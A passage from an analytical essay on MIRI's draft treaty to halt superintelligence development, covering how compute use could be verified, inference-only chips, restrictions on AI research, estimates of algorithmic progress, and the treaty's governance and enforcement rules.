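The draft treats machines as separate clusters if the links between them carry no more than 25 gigabits per second. On these figures, such links would slow a training run but not prevent it. A limit of one gigabit per second would be much better, but only while training needs frequent exchanges between machines. Researchers have been looking for methods that need fewer exchanges, which is one reason the draft would ban research on distributed training. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates distributed training as difficult to reverse.

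Inspectors also can't slow every link between chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip and even inference needs fast links within a group. A group of 16 H100s would be no more dangerous than the clusters that owners are allowed to keep undeclared. But NVIDIA now sells racks that link 72 newer chips, each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s. One such rack could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in about 65 days.

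Reinforcement learning makes the traffic harder to interpret. A model trained this way spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, and updates its weights less often. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the effects of this shift towards inference depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or as part of a more complex training programme inside the lab. An inspector who measures only traffic might not be able to tell which.

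### Declaring the work and rerunning samples of it

Article VII also lets the technical body require operators to declare what their chips do, and lets it rerun some of that work as a check. An operator would keep a log of inputs and outputs and hand over a digital fingerprint of it, so that any later change to the log could be detected. Officials would pick entries at random, repeat the calculations on chips they control, and compare the results. They wouldn't need to check many entries. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

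Chips don't always produce exactly the same result when they rerun a calculation, because they may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Officials therefore have to accept small discrepancies, which an operator could use to smuggle out hidden data, such as pieces of a training run. Reruns also can't detect work that never appears in the log. If a cluster did permitted work 90% of the time and trained a model in the rest, its log could leave out the training and still contain only true entries.

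A post on the Alignment Forum, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, estimates how far inspectors would have to close these gaps. Its author would want at least one of the following before being confident that checks on inference would substantially slow training with today's algorithms:

- The operator can account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, for instance by filling idle capacity with puzzles whose answers officials can check.
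- The chips' memory gets wiped every few minutes, which would destroy the half-trained weights.
- Reruns are exact enough to leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. William Fithian, a statistician who studies how to enforce a pause, also says the tools are still in development and will take time to become solid.

Even accounting for 95% of the computation would be far too loose for MIRI's cap. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the missing 5% would be equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could do 10^24 operations in 56 hours. To shrink the gap to 16 chips, the number that may stay undeclared, inspectors would have to account for 99.984% of the computation. The post aims at the easier goal of slowing frontier training, but MIRI would need slow cables or memory wipes in addition to such accounting.

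*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, won't be enough between states that distrust each other. Inspectors would then need to know more about what each job was for, which would expose more of the companies' and governments' secrets.

### Locks inside the chips

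Engineers could also build controls into the chips. Article VII mentions remote switches that would let the Executive Council disable chips when it couldn't verify compliance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible design with about a thousand small locks spread across each chip. Each lock generates a random number, and whoever holds a secret key signs that number to issue a licence. The lock tests the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in the circuit, so a software update can't replace the key. By the paper's calculation, which assumes two licences per lock per day, the chance that an old licence would match a new random number over five years is about 1 in 10^25.

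A lock of this kind can't distinguish training from inference, but it would provide leverage over a government that expels the inspectors, because its chips would stop working within about half a day. That would help with breakout time more than any camera could. However, the design is for future chips and wouldn't affect the millions already in use. Scher and colleagues warn that current technology for remote monitoring probably has security flaws that would let owners get around it. Until it matures, they expect that chips will have to be either inspected on site or turned off.

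Someone also has to control the key that signs the licences. If each licence needs both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could shut down the other's data centres, along with the hospitals and banks that depend on them, by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, a government could expel the inspectors and keep licensing its own chips. Giving the key to the Executive Council would not solve the problem, because the United States and China are its first members, and if they had to agree on a shutdown, each could protect its own chips.

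### Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

All of this applies to sites that a state has declared. For hidden sites and secret projects, the draft relies mainly on Article X.

The first source of information is national intelligence. Member states may watch each other with satellites, intercepted signals and similar means, and they promise not to interfere with this monitoring or hide things from it. The drafters took this language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The technical body would have no spies, because Scher and colleagues think states already have strong reasons to gather intelligence themselves. The body would pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and each would run its own verification effort. There is some precedent for this working, since the IAEA demanded a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production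 after receiving intelligence from member states.

The second source is insiders. Employees, contractors, officials and suppliers could report violations anonymously. States would have to protect them and their families from retaliation, offer asylum, and treat any confidentiality agreement that prevented reporting as void. The drafters consider paying whistleblowers too, but worry that governments would see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

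Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose each person in a secret programme has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With ten people, it is under 10%. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose its people carefully and might keep their families within its reach.

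If a tip looks credible, a state can ask for a challenge inspection. The host country must give access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The host could delete a training run and load a chatbot in that time, but it would struggle to remove a thousand chips from a guarded building. At an undeclared site, finding the chips is enough to show a violation, because a hidden cluster breaks the treaty whatever it is running.

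The limit of 20 inspections a year in each country is more worrying. If analysts listed 200 equally suspicious buildings and one contained a hidden cluster, 20 visits would have a 10% chance of including it. That might be enough for a large data centre, which other evidence would probably have singled out already, but it would be poor protection against small ones.

The voting rule is worse because a challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each veto any inspection on their own territory. The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The drafters say that a credible threat of detection is critical, but their text largely removes that threat for the two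 countries most able to build a superintelligence. A veto would make the other government suspicious, but that government would still have to guess what was in the building. Copying the convention's rule would be a simple improvement, though it's unclear whether either country would sign it.

### The hardwired pause

Most of these difficulties exist because the same chip can train a model and run one. In early October 2026, 26 researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which could run only approved models. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, points out that such chips couldn't advance the frontier even if somebody stole or smuggled them.

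Such a chip is possible because inference only runs a model forwards to get a prediction, without calculating corrections or changing the weights. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict the operations that training needs. Somebody could in principle still train a model by changing its weights at random, running it forwards and keeping the changes that helped, but this is far less efficient.

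A stricter design makes the weights part of the chip's wiring, so nobody can change them. According to the newsletter *AI baked into silicon*, the start-up Taalas can adapt its chip to a different model by altering two of about 100 metal layers, which takes roughly two months. Chinese researchers, some of them at the chipmaker Cambricon, propose a similar chip in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), but to save energy rather than to enforce a treaty.

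The economist Barry Eichengreen and two of his co-authors, Fithian and Holliday, explain in Mint why such chips are still rare. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so few companies want to build one permanently into a chip. A pause would remove that objection, but the companies that own the approved models could become monopolists. And if someone found a dangerous fault in a hardwired model, the only complete repair would be to replace the chip.

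The plan would also need inspectors, at least for the first years, because governments would have to find and monitor existing chips until factories had made enough replacements. Chipmakers added about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At that rate, replacing the whole stock would take about a year and a half, plus the time to design the new chips and switch production to them.

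The authors are optimistic about this interim period because cheating would have to happen on such a large scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If the chips were only as fast as H100s, 100,000 of them would perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in five months. Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. The paper also assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can verify the other's compliance.

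A census that missed 0.1% of 20 million H100-equivalents would leave 20,000 uncounted. A single owner of all 20,000 would need a little over two years to repeat the Astra run, but only 14 hours to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The census could therefore be accurate enough to hold the frontier where it is but not nearly accurate enough to enforce that cap.

The weak point is the length of the pause. The proposed length is about ten years, or "a decade or more" according to the article in Mint, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 59,000 in ten years, and sixteen H100s could then train a model like Astra in 16 days. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the factor would be 58, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about nine months. A pause would probably slow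 progress, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. Secret chip factories also become more practical over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that they can't make frontier chips today, but could make chips good enough to matter once a dangerous model needs less computing.

The proposal still gives MIRI a reason to reconsider its draft. Inference-only chips would largely answer MIRI's main objection to destroying the old chips, because people could keep many of the services they already use. A state that wanted to break out would first have to get its factories making training chips again. *AI breakout time*, a forum post, cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for an agreement built around such delays, and blames the deal's collapse on politics rather than its design. Someone who firmly holds the first-try premise should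 probably prefer the hardwired version to MIRI's, if the replacement chips work as advertised.

The plan also allows internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared work. Inspectors would have to watch these preserves about as closely as MIRI wants to watch every data centre, but there would be far fewer preserves to watch.

### When the permitted models can do AI research

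The danger discussed so far is that somebody trains a new model. Both plans let people go on using approved models for almost anything. The November 2025 draft justifies this with an assumption about the models of August 2025, which didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence substantially closer. The draft describes this as fortunate, because it is much easier to confirm that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work.

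A year later, the assumption looked much weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models, and people supervised the work, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. But rating errors would have to be very large to explain the whole increase. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

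These figures come from a company that can test its ideas on enormous numbers of chips. Under the treaty, an AI system could suggest a thousand improvements, but researchers could legally try them only in small runs. The lack of experiments might slow progress, though it is hard to say how much. Even a moderate speedup from AI would cause trouble for the treaty. If AI help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given ability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. Astra used about 1,300 times as much computing as MIRI's cap allows. Better methods would make up that difference in six and a half years at the slower pace and in a little over three at the faster pace.

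AI systems that can do research would also make secret projects harder to detect, because a project that needs ten people and many AI agents has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 200 people. In the earlier illustration, the yearly chance that someone reports the project falls from 87% to under 10%.

The project might not need hidden chips. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The drafters based the 16-chip limit on how fast those chips could train a model, not on what they could do by running a capable one continuously.

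According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would have to make sure that chips running a model capable of forbidden research aren't being used for it. The paper suggests automatic filters that scan all prompts, outputs and tool use. It notes that inference needs few chips, so the filters would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

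This would be a much bigger intrusion than measuring cables. People tell chatbots about their medical worries and their employers' plans, and the filters would have to scan all of it. The filters would also raise many false alarms. Suppose people send a billion requests a day and 1,000 of them are forbidden research. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would produce 990 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Even human reviewers would find many of the alarms hard to settle, because a request to make some matrix arithmetic run faster could come from a hospital or from someone training a forbidden model.

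AI companies already filter for some dangers, such as biological weapons, so the technology partly exists. But Scher and colleagues don't know how comprehensive that filtering is, or whether it would stay reliable with more capable models. They also write that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means, and that checking might eventually become impossible. *The Closing Window* rates the rise of inference scaling and new approaches to AI as almost impossible to reverse.

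Governments could avoid reading everyone's conversations by withdrawing the models that are good at AI research. Miotti's 2023 draft would do something like this, since it bans the use of any model above its cap. Weaker models could stay available with lighter checks. Withdrawing models would break MIRI's promise that people could keep the AI services they have, and it would be difficult to enforce for models whose weights are already public. The hardwired pause involves a similar choice about which models to put on its approved list. Holliday says that inference-only chips would prevent an AI from improving itself by training successors. That is true of those chips, but an approved model could still invent a better training method, and somebody with hidden training chips could use it. So the list would have to exclude models that are good at AI research, or their users would need monitoring.

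### How much undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate

The case for these checks does not depend on the premise that alignment must work on the first try. A state that limits its own AI development wants to know that its rival is doing the same, whether it fears extinction, war or unemployment. Even two governments that agreed only to slow down a little would have to check how each other's chips were being used.

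Checks must be more reliable if alignment has to work on the first try. If a violation only gives the cheater a temporary lead, the other side can respond once it finds out. Inspectors then need to catch violations often enough to deter them, and a 50% chance of detection might be enough. If one undetected training run could kill everyone, 50% is far too low, and the risk also accumulates over time. For example, if a secret project had a 5% chance of succeeding each year, the total chance would be 23% over five years and 79% over thirty. Keeping the thirty-year total below 5% would require a yearly chance under 0.2%. No method in Article VII has been shown to be nearly that reliable, which gives people who accept the premise another reason to want fewer training chips in the world as well as better inspectors.

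Governments that believe the premise also have little reason to cheat, because they expect that winning the race would kill them too. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to defect illusory for this reason. If every government with enough chips accepted the premise, inspectors would mostly be looking for criminals and eccentrics. But the drafters also invite countries to join over concerns about jobs, terrorism or the balance of power, and a government that joined for those reasons might still think a secret superintelligence was worth having.

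## Restrictions on AI research

Inspectors can count chips and the operations used in training, but better training methods can produce more capable models with the same amount of both. Articles VIII and IX of MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty therefore restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they don't think a lasting halt can work without it.

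### What researchers could and couldn't do

Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of slipping under the treaty's thresholds
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

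The restrictions cover chip research mainly to protect the inspections. More efficient chips do the same work with less electricity, so a data centre full of them is easier to hide. A new way of making chips could also allow production outside the few factories that officials watch.

Officials in the treaty's Research Controls division would class restricted work as either controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could do banned research, or help with it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. If a company in one country hired someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, the drafters wanted all three governments to be responsible. They left the division to decide which methods belong in each class, and it could reclassify them later.

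Research on particular applications stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general AI abilities. The draft lists medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks as examples.

The September draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website was broader than the November draft. It restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. The November draft can also restrict research into other kinds of AI, but only if the work would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification.

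### How officials would check

Article IX would require each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them where the limits are, and punishes violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. The drafters think penalties may have to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest governments could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

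American and Chinese officials would also interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, and the home government could oversee the interviews. The officials would track where these people work and could place auditors inside risky organisations such as former AI labs. The September draft also included tracking researchers' whereabouts.

Scher and colleagues think restricting AI research may be feasible because, by their estimate, only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They reached that figure by adding up the published contributors to six models (2,708) and allowing for companies that publish no such list. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI, which is far too many to track.

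Staffing the interviews wouldn't be hard. Interviewing 5,000 people four times a year would mean 20,000 interviews. If each official did two a day for 220 days a year, this would take about 45 officials, or 90 if each interview needed one American and one Chinese official. Covering all 70,000 conference attendees with these pairs would take about 1,300.

The headcounts cover the people who built the models of 2025, so they are less reassuring about who will find the next important method. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a similar group might not be on anyone's list.

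### Why a compute cap needs limits on research

If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 once the requirement has fallen 100-fold, which happens after

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

By then, a training run that is now at the treaty's ban threshold would not have to be reported, and sixteen undeclared H100s could complete it in about a week. Officials could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

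The example concerns abilities that models already have. Suppose that training a dangerous AI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a figure invented for illustration. If better methods cut the required compute to a third each year, the training run would fit under the cap after 8.4 years and would no longer have to be reported after 12.6.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A jump like that would give officials little warning. A different kind of AI might need far less computing from the start. Current models learn from much more data than a person does, which the drafters take as a sign that much more efficient methods exist.

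### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval alone means the 100-fold fall could take from 2.5 to 7.9 years.

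Later statistical estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues, using their common scale for benchmarks, got sixfold a year, though their results ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the model family used for calibration. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses tenfold including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher got 16-fold or 60-fold from models of 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results were averaged, and expected about 20-fold for the following year.

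Experiments give lower figures. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models using typical designs and public datasets from various years between 2019 and 2025. The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better model design a factor of 3.7.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the past decade's main innovations. They attribute most of the gains to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs. They estimate 2.1-fold progress a year at the scale of 2023's notable models. At very small scales, they find roughly 1.5-fold progress a year, or about 76-fold over eleven years, which is close to the podcast's result.

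| Source | Yearly improvement | Time for 10^24 FLOP to become 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57× | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 6.2 years |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2 years |
| MIRI | 20× | 1.5 years |

These estimates measure somewhat different things. Scher's covers catching up with abilities that someone has already reached, which is easier when a bigger model exists to learn from. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and most synthetic data, which have probably driven much of the recent progress. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest runs.

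Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute five years earlier. The newer model scores much higher on a broad exam-style benchmark, and the gap implies two- to fivefold progress a year. At that rate, the 100-fold fall would take about three to seven years. The drafters' example therefore holds up fairly well, although a single benchmark can't establish the rate.

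### Whether the cap would slow research by itself

If most gains depend on ever larger training runs, a compute cap might stop much progress without a ban on research. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computing, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Some methods look unimpressive in small training runs, so researchers who can't do large ones may never find out which methods work.

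*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing power to use them. In that case, AI capabilities level off soon after training runs stop growing. But the paper acknowledges that researchers who were short of computing power for a long time might develop methods that suit small runs.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used. A cap at the amount needed to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of these innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. The experiments for the transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP in total, or 1/250 of the reporting threshold in MIRI's treaty. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*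 (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop progress, because some advances help at any scale.

These findings are compatible. Barnett estimated how much compute it took to invent a method, excluding failed attempts and later large-scale tests, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the methods helped. The transformer took little compute to invent and became very valuable in large training runs.

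MIRI's cap would also allow fairly large experiments, up to about 77 times the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. But Barnett found that the compute needed for new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that growth continued, half of these methods would need at least 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so the cap could start to restrict research more.

METR (2026) provides some evidence from a long-running effort to train a small language model faster. Participants made training 31 times faster between May 2024 and March 2026. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and new ones only 1.6. Many of the early gains came from catching up with frontier research. During a halt, participants would have less new frontier research to borrow from, though by March 2026 they were inventing more of their own methods.

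A cap would therefore probably slow research, but it seems unlikely to slow it enough to last for decades.

### Where restricted research begins

The November draft restricts methods that would "significantly" increase AI abilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed. To apply those words, officials have to predict how useful a method will be, which is hard if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the most important methods can look modest in small experiments.

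Small improvements also compound. Ten improvements that each make training 12% more efficient produce a threefold gain (1.12^10 ≈ 3.1), but a researcher could plausibly argue that none of them was dramatic. The September wording would have covered all ten, but it would also have covered an engineer's work to make a chatbot slightly cheaper to run.

If the podcast's experiments are right about data, an effective ban would have to cover work on training data as well as algorithms. The September draft explicitly listed choosing and generating data as frontier methods. But a publisher that cleans up an archive of scientific papers also improves the training data for any model trained on it, perhaps without intending to.

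Chip research raises a similar problem. Factories use many of the same processes to make AI chips and the processors in phones and laptops, so a freeze on improving those processes would affect much more than AI. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", which seems optimistic for this part of the draft.

To deal with vagueness in the rules, the proposed Research Controls division would take questions from researchers and clarify the rules as cases came up. The proposal compares the division to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes such decisions about nuclear secrets. That could work, but a scientist might need an official's opinion before starting an ordinary project. Under the September draft, the head of the treaty agency could also change the limits on research immediately in an emergency, as with the training thresholds.

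### Free speech and the "born secret" doctrine

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching certain methods would probably face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. The drafters' main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law, information about making nuclear weapons is what lawyers call "born secret". It is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document.

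The Supreme Court has never decided whether such a research ban is constitutional. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case as moot before the justices could rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is unresolved. They use the case to argue for an agency that can decide what the law covers. Such an agency would help with vague boundaries but wouldn't make the ban constitutional.

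The comparison with nuclear secrets is limited because restricted AI research would include much of an industry's daily work, and the drafters admit that the relevant know-how has already spread through the private sector. A government that took a 10% risk of extinction seriously could reply that the danger is at least as great as a hydrogen bomb's. It is hard to predict which argument a court would find stronger.

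The drafters also point to laws that restrict sharing knowledge. American export rules can treat telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as exporting it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors from disclosing or even using their own inventions. The government used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996. These laws show that a democracy can restrict research for security reasons, though the cryptography case shows that such restrictions may not last.

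Governments could start by restricting funding and publication, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Refusing to fund research is legally easier than forbidding it. But these restrictions would have little effect on the companies that do most of the frontier work, because they fund their own research and keep the results secret.

### Small groups and the precedents for persuading scientists

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects with many researchers and chips, but concede that a few people with ordinary hardware would be harder to find, especially if they were working on a different kind of AI. Barnett's results suggest that small groups are a concern for ordinary methods too. About half of the innovations in the list needed no more than eight H100s, and anyone may keep sixteen without declaring them. A group with sixteen couldn't train a frontier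 model, but it could find a method that helped someone else train one.

*The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors see classified programmes, even ones that do no AI research. Tracking people will also achieve less as AI systems do more of the research.

The drafters reply that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. A ban would make even undetected research harder to fund, discuss and recruit for. They also recommend paying researchers to do other work. The United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, and in 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, so they would have less reason to sell their skills.

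Governments could afford to do the same for AI researchers. Paying 5,000 of them $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. But the Soviet scientists needed work because their state had collapsed, while AI researchers would lose good jobs because of the treaty itself, and some might resent that enough to refuse the money.

The drafters' most hopeful precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Asilomar shows that scientists may accept limits when they share the worry behind them. However, the biologists gave up only certain experiments, while MIRI wants AI researchers to give up their field's main aim.

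A ban on AI research could still be useful if some people broke it. If it slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, a 100-fold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would take 25 years instead of 4.2. The ban would give much less protection against one small group that found another improvement as big as the transformer.

### Whether alignment research would be legal

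Article VIII protects research on specific applications, but alignment isn't one. Some alignment work could also make models more capable. A method that stopped models from gaming their rewards, for example, would probably improve reinforcement learning, and officials might then class the method as a restricted training method.

Most alignment research would presumably be legal, because the draft restricts only work that materially advances progress towards superintelligence or undermines verification. The drafters clearly want such research to continue, since the September version let countries contribute voluntarily to research on alignment and on how models work internally.

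But the researchers with the most useful ideas might be the ones who most needed permission, and they might not be able to publish what they found. This would weaken the argument that time without frontier training lowers the risk, since the benefit depends largely on how well researchers use that time. The treaty's drafters could fix much of this by stating that alignment work that also improves training is controlled rather than banned. Researchers could then continue that work under supervision and share sensitive results with approved colleagues.

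### How long a cap could last without a research ban

Articles VIII and IX follow from wanting a compute cap to last, not from the premise that alignment must work on the first try. A government that capped training because it feared terrorists or mass unemployment would also find the cap less effective as methods improved.

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. For a shorter pause, they could instead set the computing cap low enough to allow for progress. Six months of progress reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.7 at the threefold annual rate and 3.2 at the tenfold rate, so a cap about three times lower would cover either.

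For a pause of several years, governments could still set a much lower compute cap instead of banning research, but only if progress is slow. If progress is 2.1-fold a year, it multiplies to 41-fold over five years, and a starting cap of about 2.4×10^22 FLOP would allow for that. If it is tenfold a year, the total is 100,000-fold, and the cap would have to start at 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about three hours.

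MIRI wants an agreement that can last for decades, but no workable compute cap leaves enough margin for that. Even at 1.57-fold a year, the lowest rate in the table, thirty years of progress would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 750,000. One H100 could then match the result of a 10^24 FLOP run in under half an hour.

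## Who governs the treaty and how force may back it

MIRI's two drafts give very different bodies the power to decide whether a new training method is banned, whether a suspicious building should be inspected, and how to respond to a state that cheats. The drafts' rules on the use of force, however, are almost identical.

### A world agency or a council of two

The September 2025 draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. All member states would vote in a conference that meets at least once a year to set policy and oversee the budget. A 15-seat Executive Council would make most other decisions by majority vote, with no vetoes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) would always have seats, and the conference would elect ten other states for two-year terms.

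In the November draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can't act unless both agree. Either can also veto anything the technical body does. The council may invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they can't vote unless they become members.

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council decisions | majority of 15 | United States and China must agree |
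| Role of other states | vote in the conference, elect ten council members | may send recommendations |
| Amendments | any member can block them | take effect once the council agrees |
| Who pays | all members | council members |

Under the September design, neither superpower could block an inspection of itself. If the United States suspected China of hiding a cluster, it would need seven other votes to order an inspection. But other countries could also outvote both superpowers. The council needs only ten members present to meet, so six countries without a single frontier developer could in theory loosen the training cap for the whole world. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to sign a treaty that allows this.

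Scher and colleagues designed the November version around this problem. They expect powerful states to join only if membership serves their interests, and they think a small council can adapt the rules faster. A council of two probably can, but they also expect the council to grow, and each new member would bring another veto. If each member independently supported a sensible proposal 90% of the time, two members would both support it 81% of the time, but seven would all support it only 48% of the time. A majority vote among 15 members would almost always approve it.

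Countries other than the United States and China lose influence under the November design. Once those two agree on an amendment, it applies to all members, and a country that objects can only leave, which means giving up its large chip clusters. The treaty is cheaper for smaller countries because the council members pay the regular budget. MIRI also suggests giving countries that join access to the coalition's computing power and offering the poorer ones technical help.

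Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is hard to fit into either design because neither the United States nor China recognises it as a state. In Taiwan, the nuclear inspections that Scher and colleagues want to copy rest on a three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan also says it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

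But China would have much more influence over the new technical body than it has over the IAEA. China would help choose its head, could veto its decisions, and would receive all its information unfiltered. Taiwan would therefore be opening its most valuable factories to a body that China half controls. It might agree under American pressure, but it would reasonably want limits on what inspectors could pass on, and the draft would have to change to allow those limits.

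### From a complaint to an airstrike

Enforcement under Article XI begins when a member that suspects another of breaking the rules notifies that state, the council and the head of the technical body. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but the drafters wanted a shorter deadline for AI and think even five days may be too long. In five days, 100,000 H100s at full rated speed could do about 4×10^25 FLOP, or 40 times the cap.

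If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council can collect documents, hold closed technical meetings or order a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make it hand over hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues expect economic pressure to work on most countries, because those with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. It is less clear who could put enough pressure on those two. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both countries. That might persuade China to negotiate, but it is unclear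 who could put similar pressure on the United States.

Under Article XII, a member may take Protective Actions only if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try, in violation of the agreement. It may then sabotage AI development with cyberattacks, seize chip clusters, or use military force to destroy AI hardware and disable the facilities that support it. The target can be a state or a private group, and it doesn't have to be a member. Each member can decide to act by itself, without asking the council first.

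The drafters put several limits on this power:

- Except in emergencies, members first try sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- Force must be necessary and proportionate, and must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical".
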